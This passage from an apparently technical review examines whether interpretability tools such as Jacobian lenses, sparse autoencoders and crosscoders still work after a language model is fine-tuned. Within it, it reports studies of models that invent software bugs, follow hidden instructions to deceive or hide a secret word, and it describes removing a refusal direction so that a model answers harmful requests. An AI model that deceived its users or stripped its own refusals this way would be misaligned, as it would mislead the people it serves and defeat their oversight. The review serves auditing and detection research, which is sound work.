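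The 30 steps in the lens comparison don't represent ordinary positions, because of how Dalton selected them, and they come from only 23 addition problems and one model family. When a model adds two numbers, any carry is 1, so the 30 carry cases presumably all require the same token. The base lens might rank "1" highly after any plus sign, or the new heads might penalise that token in particular. Checking the rank of "1" before other digits would help rule out these possibilities.

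### A refitted lens for Gemma

One study, *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026), does include a lens refitted on the fine-tuned model. It examined whether models that give in to a majority still represent the reasoning behind their original answer. Each statement required an intermediate step, such as identifying Spain in "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located". The model first completed the statement alone, then answered again after three scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer. No one in the conversation named the intermediate step.

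The instruction-tuned Gemma-4-E4B switched to the majority's answer on about a quarter of the questions it had first answered correctly. The public Jacobian lens for this model was fitted on its base version, so Ni and Zou fitted a new one on the instruction-tuned version, using 100 Wikipedia passages. They checked whether the original intermediate step was among the lens's top 100 tokens when the model gave the majority's answer. They averaged this over eight layers near the output and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated entity.

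| Lens | Score above the unrelated entity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian, refitted on the instruction-tuned model | 0.237 | 0.175 to 0.299 |
| Jacobian, fitted on the base model | 0.105 | 0.065 to 0.150 |
| Logit lens | about 0.05 | |

The base-fitted lens lost more than half of the signal. Its interval still lies above zero, so it would have supported the same conclusion, but a weaker effect could easily have gone undetected.

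The two Jacobian lenses may also differ in the text used to fit them, which could explain part of the 0.13 gap between them in Gemma. Ni and Zou's checks on other models make this less likely. For Qwen3.5-4B, fitting new lenses on dialogue, Wikipedia or a mixture changed the scores by about 0.02 or less. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a new lens changed the scores at individual layers by 0.01 to 0.05.

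The cut-off at rank 100 may make the gap look larger than it is. With the refitted lens, Gemma's score was zero when only the top 10 tokens counted and 0.56 when the top 500 did. Many of the intermediate steps therefore ranked between 100 and 500, so a modest loss of precision could push many of them past the cut-off. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the lens from that of the head. If Ni and Zou used the instruction-tuned model's head with the base-fitted lens, as their formula suggests, switching to the base model's head might have recovered some of the signal, as it did in Olmo.

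A low score can also reflect the model's activations rather than a failure of the lens. The lens scored only 0.03 on Llama after the model gave in, but it scored 0.48 when Llama answered alone and 0.25 when Llama gave in without seeing its own earlier answer. The lens could therefore read these intermediate steps in Llama, so the low score probably reflects a change in what the model represented. This kind of check requires only one lens and a condition in which the concept should appear.

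Refitting the lens is more direct for anyone who has the model's weights, and it needs little data. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that a Jacobian lens fitted on ten prompts recovered hidden intermediate steps better than the logit lens or the tuned lens. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) use Jacobian lenses to detect different kinds of uncertainty. They use a separate lens for each model and estimate a new one from generic prompts if none has been published.

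### Claude before and after post-training

In Olmo and Gemma, the researchers looked for something they expected to find in the fine-tuned model. In a comparison of a model before and after post-training, however, a word may appear in only one readout either because the two versions represent different things or because the lens reads one version better.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* makes this comparison for a production version of Claude and its base model. In one prompt, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that the pain is gone. At the word "is", the post-trained model's readout included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". When the dose was a normal 1,000 mg, it included "safe" and "safely". The base model's top words were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

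Gurnee and colleagues also tested small groups of similar prompts. In nine prompts, the user mentioned a recent death while asking for practical help, such as how to preserve a relative's letters. In the post-trained model, words such as "sorry", "grief" and "sympathy" tended to reach the top of the readout while the model was still processing the user's message. In the base model, they mostly appeared only once the reply had begun. Ten prompts about hazards, such as sanding old paint without a respirator, showed the same pattern with words like "toxic" and "warning". Seven prompts that asked the model to choose something without revealing it yet also showed this pattern, and the post-trained model's eventual choice was typically at or near the top of the readout before its turn began.

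Both models wrote similar replies, so their outputs alone would not have revealed the difference. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model no longer has to predict what the user will write next, so it can use the positions in the user's message to prepare its response.

In another experiment, the models were told to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Both copied it perfectly. The table covers 40 concepts and gives the share of trials in which each kind of word reached the top five at some point in the copied sentence.

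| Instruction and word | Post-trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Told not to think of the concept: the concept itself | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Told not to think of the concept: a word beginning with "fail" | 93% | 17% |
| Told not to think of the concept: "damn" | 82% | 30% |
| Told to think of the concept: either of these reactions | 0% | 0% |

Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the post-trained model detects its own failure, but they point out that the words could be a response to the instruction instead. The forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successful attempts for comparison.

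### Was it the lens or the model?

Gurnee and colleagues write that they applied the lens "identically to both" models. This could mean that they used a single lens for both or fitted a separate one on each by the same procedure. A single lens would put the model it was not fitted on at a disadvantage. Separate lenses would avoid this, but differences between them could produce part of the contrast between the models.

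Some of the results also help check the readout. Words of sympathy reached the top in both models during the reply, so the lens can find them in the base model. In the copying experiment, the forbidden concept appeared in both models within the same copied sentence. Failure words appeared in the base model in 17 per cent of trials, so the lens can detect them there at least sometimes.

Gurnee and colleagues included a similar check in an experiment on preferences. They made the models begin an answer by choosing an option that the post-trained model had earlier rejected. Immediately afterwards, "BUT" in capitals was much stronger in the post-trained model's readout than in the base model's. When the forced answer was instead a factual error, such as the wrong capital city, related words like "false" and "although" were common in both models' readouts, so the base model's readout could show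 a conflict.

These checks make a general failure of the lens unlikely, but it could still fail at particular token positions. In Olmo, the old lens with the new head worked just before a result but failed just before a carried digit, only a few tokens away. Likewise, a lens might detect "sorry" in the base model's reply but miss it in the user's message. The most useful additional test would be to fit a lens on each model and apply both lenses to both models. If both lenses showed the words of sympathy early in the post-trained model, and neither did in the base model, the difference would almost certainly come from the activations.

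Interventions are another way to tell the two explanations apart. Gurnee and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 to write short ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. Afterwards, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" became more prominent in the readout during ordinary tasks, where nobody asked for a reflection. This could have been an effect of the lens, so they removed the directions for these words from the activations and scored the model's dishonesty from 0 to 1. In one test, the model had to summarize progress in transcripts where an agent had invented a software bug. In the other, it had a professional role and a hidden instruction to deceive.

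| Test | Model | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bugs | Original | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Invented bugs | Fine-tuned | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | Original | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Hidden instructions | Fine-tuned | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the first test, removing the directions undid most of the improvement in the fine-tuned model and did not change the original model. This would be hard to explain if fine-tuning had altered only the readout. The second test is less clear, because the removal also made the original model more deceptive, and a little under half of the improvement remained. The fine-tuned model's honesty on this test must depend partly on directions that the researchers didn't remove. They had selected the words from a list of terms about ethics and reflection, so they may have missed other relevant changes.

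## Whether sparse autoencoder features survive fine-tuning

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reused on a fine-tuned model may still reconstruct the activations well but use different features to do so, a possibility that doesn't arise with a lens. Most studies have measured reconstruction, and most of those have found that it remains good. Studies that compare which features are active have found much larger changes.

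### A base model's SAE in a chat model

In 2024, interpretability researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on pairs of base and chat models and swapped the SAEs between the models in each pair. For Mistral 7B, they used a middle layer and dictionaries of about 131,000 features. They replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted general text.

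| SAE applied to Mistral-7B Instruct | Loss recovered | Variance explained | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chat model's own | 99.01% | 69.2% | 101 |
| The base model's | 98.85% | 60.9% | 126 |

The loss-recovered score understates the difference between the two SAEs. Its scale runs from the chat model's normal loss (1.70 nats) to its loss with the activation set to zero (10.37 nats), so a change of 0.01 nats moves the score by only about 0.1 percentage points. The variance the SAE left unexplained rose by more than a quarter, from 30.8 to 39.1 per cent. On a small Qwen model, the base SAE recovered more of the chat model's loss than the chat model's own SAE did (97.6 against 95.8 per cent), although it explained much less of the variance (59 against 76 per cent).

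These figures exclude activations with extremely large norms. In Mistral-7B Instruct, about 0.2 per cent of activations fall into this group, nearly all at line breaks and the start-of-text token. When the researchers included them, the base SAE's average squared error rose from about 1,300 to 724,000, and the variance explained fell to 32 per cent. Chat templates contain many line breaks, so the excluded positions may matter for chat behaviour.

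The swap failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, even without the extreme activations. The base SAE recovered only 25 per cent of the chat model's loss, and its reconstructions were much less accurate than using the average activation every time. The researchers traced this to an unusually large difference between the base and chat weights.

A later project found a similar contrast between two models fine-tuned for specific tasks. In a Mistral model trained on mathematics, activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the base model's, and the variance explained by the base SAE fell from 68 to 58 per cent. In a Gemma 2B model trained on Python code, the average similarity was 0.67, and the base SAE reconstructed the activations very poorly. The Gemma model had been instruction-tuned before the Python training, so both stages contributed to the change. Still, comparing activations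 is a quick first check before reusing an SAE.

SAEs can also transfer well in diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens rather than writing from left to right. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested one such model, Dream-7B. SAEs trained on the base model worked about as well on the instruction-tuned version as newly trained ones did, at every depth except the deepest layer.

SAEs also tolerate some kinds of compression. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that an SAE for Gemma 3 1B left 1.1 per cent of the variance unexplained in the original model and 2.4 per cent after Wanda pruning had removed half of the weights. Wanda selects weights for removal based on both their size and the strength of their inputs. Removing the smallest weights regardless of their inputs raised the unexplained variance to 7.7 per cent. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting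 compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) likewise reports only slight losses after Wanda pruning in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B.

### New text or new weights?

An SAE trained on a base model may do worse on the chat model because the weights have changed or because the test uses conversations, which the SAE rarely saw in training. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (*Feature Drift*, 2026) separated these causes for six pairs of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, at three depths each. They trained SAEs on the base models using general text, then tested them on the base model with both general text and conversations, and on the chat model with conversations.

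Changing the text raised the unexplained variance by about 5 per cent, and changing the model added another 2 to 3 per cent. So most of the increase would have occurred without fine-tuning. For the Qwen models, both increases were very small, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9 per cent better than the reused ones, despite having a quarter as much training data. Researchers who want to know what fine-tuning changed should therefore test both models on identical text. If the goal is just a good SAE for conversations, training on conversations may help more than correcting for the change in weights.

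### The same reconstruction from different features

Chopra found a much larger change by comparing feature activities. Chopra trained a separate copy of Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on each of four tasks, passed activations from before and after this training through the same frozen SAE, and computed the cosine between the two lists of feature activities, or codes. The table shows the results at the end of training for an SAE with 262,000 features, first for the raw activations and then for the codes.

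| Training task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| Tool calls | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

Chopra used 50 examples for tool calls and 2,000 for each of the other tasks. In language inference, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

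An SAE's codes can change completely while its reconstruction stays good. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28), and the SAE may use only one of them at a time. For the activation (10, 1), the dot products are 10 and 9.88, so the SAE uses the first direction. If fine-tuning moves the activation to (10, 2), the dot products become 10 and 10.16, so the SAE switches to the second. The two activations have a cosine of 0.995, and the reconstruction error is at most 1 per cent of the squared length in both cases. But the codes have no active feature in common, so their cosine is zero.

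Large dictionaries contain many such neighbours, so a person reading the labels of the active features could get a different description of the same text, even when good reconstruction shows that the dictionary still covers the activations.

### How much of the change could thresholds produce?

Part of the gap between 0.960 and 0.557 arises because vectors with a high cosine can still differ noticeably. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 differ by 28 per cent of that length. Raw activations may also share a large component that hardly varies from text to text. Chopra's SAEs subtract a constant vector before encoding, which can remove much of this component. If it held 80 per cent of the squared length, a raw cosine of 0.96 would correspond to a cosine of only 0.80 for the rest.

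The SAE's thresholds can amplify small changes much further. Suppose every feature has a threshold of 4. Before fine-tuning, ten features have an input of 4.1 and five have 3.9, so ten are active. Fine-tuning lowers five of the active features to 3.9 and raises the five inactive ones to 4.1. The cosine between the old and new inputs is above 0.999, but the cosine between the old and new activations is only 0.5 because half of the active features have been replaced.

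This requires features near their thresholds to make up a large part of the code. If these features hold a share s of the code's squared length, and they all turn off and are replaced by others of equal strength, the cosine is 1 − s, so a fall to 0.557 would need a share of 44 per cent. If nothing replaced them, the cosine would be the square root of 1 − s, and the share would have to be 69 per cent. Chopra counts the features that cross their thresholds but doesn't report how much of the code they account for, so thresholds could explain anything from a small part of the fall to nearly all of it.

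Chopra does not test whether a random change of the same size would move the codes as far as fine-tuning does. One could test this by adding to each original activation a random vector as long as the shift from fine-tuning. A stricter test would draw the vector from the directions in which activations normally vary, since an SAE may barely respond to others. If the cosine also fell to about 0.56 in this test, Chopra's result would be little evidence of an effect specific to fine-tuning. Chopra also gives no reconstruction error, so it isn't clear how well the SAE still fits the fine-tuned activations.

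The results suggest that how much the codes change depends on the direction of the shift or the kind of text, as well as the size of the shift. At layer 22, the raw cosine was 0.980 after training on refusals and 0.976 after training on tool calls, yet the codes changed far more with refusals. But each figure comes from test examples of its own task, and there were only 13 examples of tool calls.

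Chopra also concludes that safety training affects early layers most, because 30 features flipped between active and inactive at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. Those totals depend on how many directions of change were flagged as unusual, because the method took the ten most affected features for each one. It flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The cosines in the table suggest the opposite conclusion, since the codes changed more at layer 22.

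### Old features in new places

Galichin and colleagues also compared which features were active when base and chat models were run on the same general text. They selected tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13 to 17 per cent of all tokens, depending on depth. On these tokens, the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either was between 0.1 and 0.5. Their SAEs always activate 100 features per token, so the two models shared between about 18 and 67 of them.

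They call this feature drift. They think fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features become active and doesn't need to create new ones. To support this, they show that the SAE's reconstruction of a chat activation was closer to that activation than the base model's activation was. The squared error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations.

The dictionary must therefore capture some of what changed. But an SAE with 65,536 directions might also approximate a new direction by combining old ones, so fine-tuning could still have introduced new concepts. The overlap figures also lack a baseline. Bolik and colleagues' adjective tests showed that many features can disappear without any change to the model. Measuring the overlap between two similar texts in the base model would show how unusual the fine-tuning figures are.

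A case study on refusals gives stronger evidence for reuse. Galichin and colleagues computed a refusal direction in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B by subtracting its average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. They then selected base SAE features that were more active on harmful requests, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's, and combined the features in each set to approximate the refusal direction.

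The approximation built from 64 features selected from the chat model had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, and the one built from 64 features selected from the base model had 0.34. Only five features were in both selections. Both approximations were then tested in the chat model.

| Features selected using | Safe responses to harmful requests after removing the direction | Refusals of harmless requests after adding the direction |
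|---|---|---|
| Chat activations | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base activations | about 70% | under 5% |

Before the removal, all responses to harmful requests were safe. The chat model's refusals therefore depend on directions that an SAE found in the base model, even though most of those features weren't the ones that best separated harmful from harmless requests in the base model. The prompt format may have contributed to the difference, because the chat model received its usual template and the base model received only the request and a line break. The test also covered only a fitted combination of 64 directions, so the effects of single features could still have changed.

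SAEs are more reliable for showing that some features changed than for identifying which ones. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a model through reinforcement learning with fixed SAEs of several designs. For the features that became most active, the best matches between sparse designs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.30, compared with 0.05 for random directions. But all the designs showed the same broad trend, in which format features became more active and content features became less active.

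### Crosscoders and features that only look new

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once. It takes both models' activations on the same text and computes one activity f for each feature, but it has a separate decoder direction for each model:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

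If a feature helps to reconstruct only the chat model's activations, training should shrink its base direction to zero. Researchers therefore compared the lengths of each feature's base and chat directions, and treated features whose base direction was close to zero as products of fine-tuning.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this can be wrong. The original crosscoder keeps its features sparse with the penalty

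$$\lambda \sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

which charges for the length of each direction. Suppose a feature has an activity of 1 and really contributes a vector of length c to one model. The best length b for its decoder direction minimises (c − b)² + λb, which gives b = c − λ/2, or zero if c is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a contribution of 1 in the chat model becomes 0.8, and a contribution of 0.15 in the base model becomes 0. The feature looks new although the base model has a weak version of it. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

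Shared features can also look new when their contribution to the base model is strong. A feature with directions of length 1 in both models adds 2λ to the crosscoder's penalty when its activity is 1. If the crosscoder instead learns separate base and chat features that point the same way, each adds λ, so the total is the same and the penalty doesn't favor the single shared feature. In real crosscoders, Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly base-only and chat-only features with a cosine similarity of 1.

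To detect both problems, they measured how well each chat-only direction explained the base model's activations compared with the chat model's. They did this separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder had reconstructed and the part it had missed. On the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, and most failed this check.

A crosscoder with the BatchTopK rule largely avoided the problem. This rule keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of text, so the training loss doesn't need to penalise vector length directly. It also discourages duplicate features, because two copies use two of the limited activations instead of one. Most of its chat-only features passed, including features for false claims by the user, questions about the model's feelings, and different reasons to refuse.

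Minder and colleagues then tested whether these features affect the model's output. They added the chat-specific contributions to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's upper layers, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. Replacing all the base model's feature contributions with the chat model's reduced the divergence by 59 per cent over whole responses and by 78 per cent near the start. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the more chat-specific half of the selected features reduced it by 50 per cent near the start, compared with 6 per cent for the other half. In the original crosscoder, ranking features by the lengths of their directions didn't identify the more influential half.

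Over whole responses, however, the part that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part they reconstructed. Much of the chat model's behaviour is therefore missing from the list of features. Minder and colleagues also say that a crosscoder can't be used to tell whether a chat-only feature is new or an old feature that became active in different places, so their results are compatible with Galichin and colleagues' account of refusals.

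BatchTopK can also lead to the opposite mistake, where the crosscoder misses features specific to fine-tuning. Narrow fine-tuning, such as training a model to believe one false fact, changes activations so little that a crosscoder lowers its training loss more by using its limited places for common shared features. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore added a training term that rewards predicting the difference between the two models' activations using only features outside a reserved shared group. They tested ten fine-tuned models with one to nine billion parameters. In each, they took the three features that seemed most specific to fine-tuning and found directions that could produce or suppress the trained behaviour.

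The number of new features also seems to depend on the training method. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained one crosscoder on three versions of Qwen3-4B: the base model, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features that were strongly specific to one model, while reinforcement learning mostly kept the shared features and changed their strength. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B. Comparing the two fine-tuned versions is more informative than either count alone, because artefacts of the crosscoder would affect both, though not necessarily to the same extent.

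### Has the information gone, or only moved?

An SAE feature's encoder works much like a probe with a threshold, since both compute the dot product of an activation with a fixed direction. Duan's tests of frozen probes therefore help explain why a feature might stop responding to its concept. The tests included 2,520 comparisons across four concepts and six layers.

Duan found that LoRA training often reduced the probes' accuracy and made about 14 per cent of them unusable, with an AUC below 0.70, while quantisation made none unusable. Combining the two was worse than either alone, with large drops in 54 per cent of tests when Duan used an adapter trained on an already quantised model. Merging the LoRA correction into the weights gave almost the same results as keeping it separate, so the weight change itself must have caused the loss.

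Retrained probes regained nearly all of the lost accuracy, so the information had mostly moved to a different direction. But Duan checked only 42 cases, so a few concepts outside those cases could still have been lost.

Changes in a model's behaviour do not reliably predict which probes will fail. Training on refusals left the refusal probes comparatively stable, while training the model to remove personal data from text did the most damage to the probes for personal data. Duan got better predictions from measurements of the original model, such as a probe's accuracy and the distance between the two classes. These predicted how much different probes would degrade, with rank correlations of about 0.67 to 0.72 on updates, concepts or models left out of the fitting.

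If SAE features behave in the same way, a feature can stop responding after fine-tuning even though the model still represents its concept. The concept's signal may have fallen below the feature's threshold or moved into the direction of another feature. Training a probe for the concept on the fine-tuned model's activations would distinguish these cases from a real loss.

### Repairing an SAE

The simplest way to repair an old SAE is to continue training it on the fine-tuned model's activations. The researchers who swapped SAEs in Mistral did this with 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for a new SAE. With the extreme activations included, the variance explained rose from 32 to 65 per cent, close to the 69 per cent of an SAE trained from scratch. The repaired SAE also used fewer features than either the old SAE or the one trained from scratch. The researchers didn't check whether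 its features were still as easy to interpret.

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, 2026) trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five rounds, each time on text written by the model from the previous round. They trained matching control models on the same amount of human-written text. After five rounds, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. This procedure degrades a model more than most fine-tuning does, but the controls separate the effect of model-written text from the effect of further training.

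The original SAEs fitted the models worse with each round, compared with the controls. In Gemma, the fit changed little at layer 5, moderately at layer 12 and greatly at layer 19, which is consistent with the stronger drift that Chopra found in later layers. Further training of the SAEs removed most of the reconstruction gap in both models.

In Pythia, however, repairing the SAE didn't restore individual features. Gupte and colleagues trained probes to recognise concepts from the one, two or five most useful features, or from all of them. Probes that used all the features did about as well as in the controls, but probes limited to a few still did worse after the repair. The information was still in the SAE's code but was spread over more features. In Gemma, repair mostly removed this problem.

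They explain how this can happen with a linear autoencoder, which has no thresholds. If the columns of W are its decoder directions and Q is any rotation, then WQ gives the same reconstruction:

$$(WQ)(WQ)^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$$

Suppose one feature records whether a text is about law and another records whether it is in French. After a rotation of 45 degrees, each feature responds to a mixture of both properties. A probe can still recover either property from the two features together, but neither feature has a clear meaning by itself. Reconstruction alone can't prevent this mixing, but an SAE's sparsity rule should discourage it, so it won't necessarily happen. Gupte and colleagues also trained only one sequence of models per condition, so the difference between Pythia and Gemma may not generalize.

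Instead of retraining the SAE, one can convert activations between the two models. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps in both directions. For a base model 0 and a fine-tuned model 1, these would be

$$h_0 \approx P h_1 + p, \qquad h_1 \approx R h_0 + r$$

An SAE for the base model then becomes one for the fine-tuned model:

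$$W_{\text{enc}}' = W_{\text{enc}}P, \quad b_{\text{enc}}' = W_{\text{enc}}p + b_{\text{enc}}, \quad d_i' = R d_i, \quad b_{\text{dec}}' = R b_{\text{dec}} + r$$

The encoder uses P and the decoder uses R because a change of coordinates affects reading and writing directions differently. Fitting the maps requires only activations from both models on the same text.

Chen and colleagues used this method between models of different sizes, where it worked only partly. An SAE moved from Gemma-2-2B to the 9-billion-parameter version left 0.42 of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.21 for a good SAE. One reason is that the smaller model's activations have fewer dimensions, a problem that doesn't arise between a base model and its fine-tuned copy. On Pythia, further training that started from a converted SAE reached high explained variance with 30 to 50 per cent less computation. Vectors that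 change the language of a response carried over well for some languages and poorly for others.

Duan's repair of stale probes used only the map from the new activations to the old ones. For personal data, the most affected concept, it brought the AUC back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. However, fitting such a map makes the new activations resemble the old ones as closely as possible, so it may remove some of the differences that someone comparing the models is trying to find. Duan's concepts were mostly properties of the prompt that both versions of a model could represent, which is the easier case.

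### Do the features still promote the same tokens?

Reconstruction results don't show whether a feature's link to output tokens survives fine-tuning. With the SAE frozen, a feature's decoder direction d stays fixed, so its direct effect on the logits changes only by (W₁ − W₀)d, where W₀ and W₁ are the unembedding matrices before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning often barely changes this matrix, so the list of tokens the feature most promotes can look almost the same even if the feature has become useless.

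In the Gemma model trained on Python code, the features' token scores had an average correlation of 0.95 with those from the original model, but only because W_U had barely changed. The features' activities on the same text had an average correlation of 0.39, and the SAE couldn't reconstruct the activations.

The experiments on SAEs and crosscoders differ in how close they come to testing what a feature does to the output.

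| Experiment | Tests reconstruction | Compares feature activities or codes | Tests an effect on the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped SAEs in Mistral, Qwen and Gemma | Yes | No | Only the overall loss |
| Chopra | No | Yes | No |
| Galichin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Refusals, using up to 64 features together |
| Minder and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Next-token probabilities, using large groups of features |
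| Kassem and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Responses after steering with single features |
| Gupte and colleagues, five rounds of training | Yes | Through probes | No |

None of the experiments in the table compares the tokens that the same feature promotes before and after fine-tuning. Kassem and colleagues came closest by steering with single features, but they chose features for their connection with fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether an ordinary feature kept its old effect.

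Such a test would need few new tools. One could amplify a feature from the base model's SAE by the same amount in the base and fine-tuned models, using the same neutral prompt, and compare which output tokens it promotes most. Arad and colleagues' output score could help select features with a clear effect in the base model. For a repaired or retrained SAE, the comparison would also need a baseline from an SAE trained with a second random seed.

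## Naming what fine-tuning changed by decoding the difference between two models

Another way to find out what fine-tuning taught a model is to run the base and fine-tuned models on the same text, take the difference between their activations, and decode that difference into tokens. Leaving normalisation aside, the result is W₀J₀(h₁ − h₀), the part of the change in token scores that comes from the change in activations. Whatever the two activations share cancels out, so a change too small to show up in either model's own readout can still dominate the decoded difference.

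Subtracting one model's activations from the other's only makes sense if both models use roughly the same directions for the same things. In the earlier example of a harmless rotation, the activation (4, 3) became (−3, 4). The difference is (−7, 1), which the old head scores as −7 for A and 1 for B. This would suggest that training had pushed the model from A towards B, although its behaviour was unchanged. So when the decoded tokens match the topic of the fine-tuning data, that is indirect evidence that the base model's directions kept their meaning. A meaningless list of tokens is harder to interpret, because the change may vary from one text to the next. The decoded tokens also don't show how large the change was, since the final normalisation scales small and large differences to the same length.

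### The activation difference lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed a procedure that requires no knowledge of the fine-tuning data. They run both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text, keep the first five tokens of each, and average the difference at the middle layer. This gives one vector for each position j:

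$$\bar\delta_j = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{1,j}(x) - h_{0,j}(x)\big]$$

The researchers decode the differences between the two models' activations with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which gave clearer results. Patchscope uses a prompt that pairs several words with copies of themselves and ends in a question mark. The researchers replace the activation at the last token with a scaled copy of the difference and record which token the model predicts. They also steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the difference while it answers unrelated questions. Steering doesn't require a lens, but it still assumes that subtracting one model's activations from the other's gives a meaningful result.

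One of the models tested had learned to prefer cats from training only on number sequences. Patchscope's top tokens for it included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Steering the model turned a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist into one about cats and coffee.

To measure how useful such readouts are, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both models. The agent had to describe what the fine-tuning was for, and another language model graded its answer from 1 to 5. The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

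| Agent | Broad objective identified (grade 2 or more) | Detailed description (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Readouts and five prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Readouts only | 82% | 24% |
| Fifty prompts, no readouts | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 requires little. For models trained on false facts about baking, for example, the agent only had to identify the topic. The readouts therefore reveal the topic of the training data much better than they reveal exactly what the model learned. The crosscoder that Kassem and colleagues designed for narrow fine-tuning did about as well without an agent that questions the model.

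### Why narrow training leaves such a clear trace

The topic showed up even though the passages had nothing to do with cats or baking. Minder and colleagues think this is because the models overfit. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by always representing "cake", and nothing in the data penalises it for doing so on unrelated text.

They tested this by removing the constant shift. With P as the projection onto the difference vector, they replaced that one component of the fine-tuned activation with the base model's:

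$$h' = P h_0 + (I - P)h_1$$

Replacing this direction raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested. On ordinary text, it lowered the loss in the Qwen and Llama models, as expected if the shift were harmful outside the training topic. In Gemma 3 1B, it slightly raised the loss on ordinary text, but so did replacing other directions. The researchers attribute this to a larger difference between the two Gemma models' representations. The Gemma readouts still carried information about the topic, so the method seems to tolerate some drift.

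Adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the trace. With 4,000 unrelated documents for every 40,000 about the false facts, the readouts were much less informative, and with equal amounts, no agent averaged above grade 2. A one-billion-parameter Llama model also learned the false facts less well with the added text, so weaker learning may partly explain its weaker trace.

### Testing whether the old directions still work

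*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether a reader fitted on the original model works on its fine-tuned versions. The reader consists of two networks. The first describes an activation in ordinary language, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. If fine-tuning has changed what the directions mean, the reconstruction should get worse.

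They applied readers for four models to 20 fine-tuned versions of each model, all trained to hide a secret word in a guessing game. The table gives the median shift in the activations and the average change in the share of variance explained. A shift of 1 roughly equals the usual spread between unrelated prompts in the original model.

| Model | Shift, game prompts | Change in variance explained | Shift, neutral prompts | Change in variance explained |
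|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0.09 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.52 | −0.05 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | −0.31 | 0.18 | −0.08 |

For three of the four models, the original model's reader worked about as well after fine-tuning as before, or better. Where it improved, the fine-tuned activations may just be easier to describe, so the improvement doesn't mean the directions became more stable. Llama's reader did much worse on game prompts, partly because the activations moved further and partly because its performance fell more for each unit of movement. The original Qwen reader was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens.

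Blasi Núñez and colleagues also checked whether adding and subtracting activations within a single model gives readable results, using analogies such as king − man + woman. At the position of the word itself, 80 to 87 per cent of the descriptions contained the expected answer, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word.

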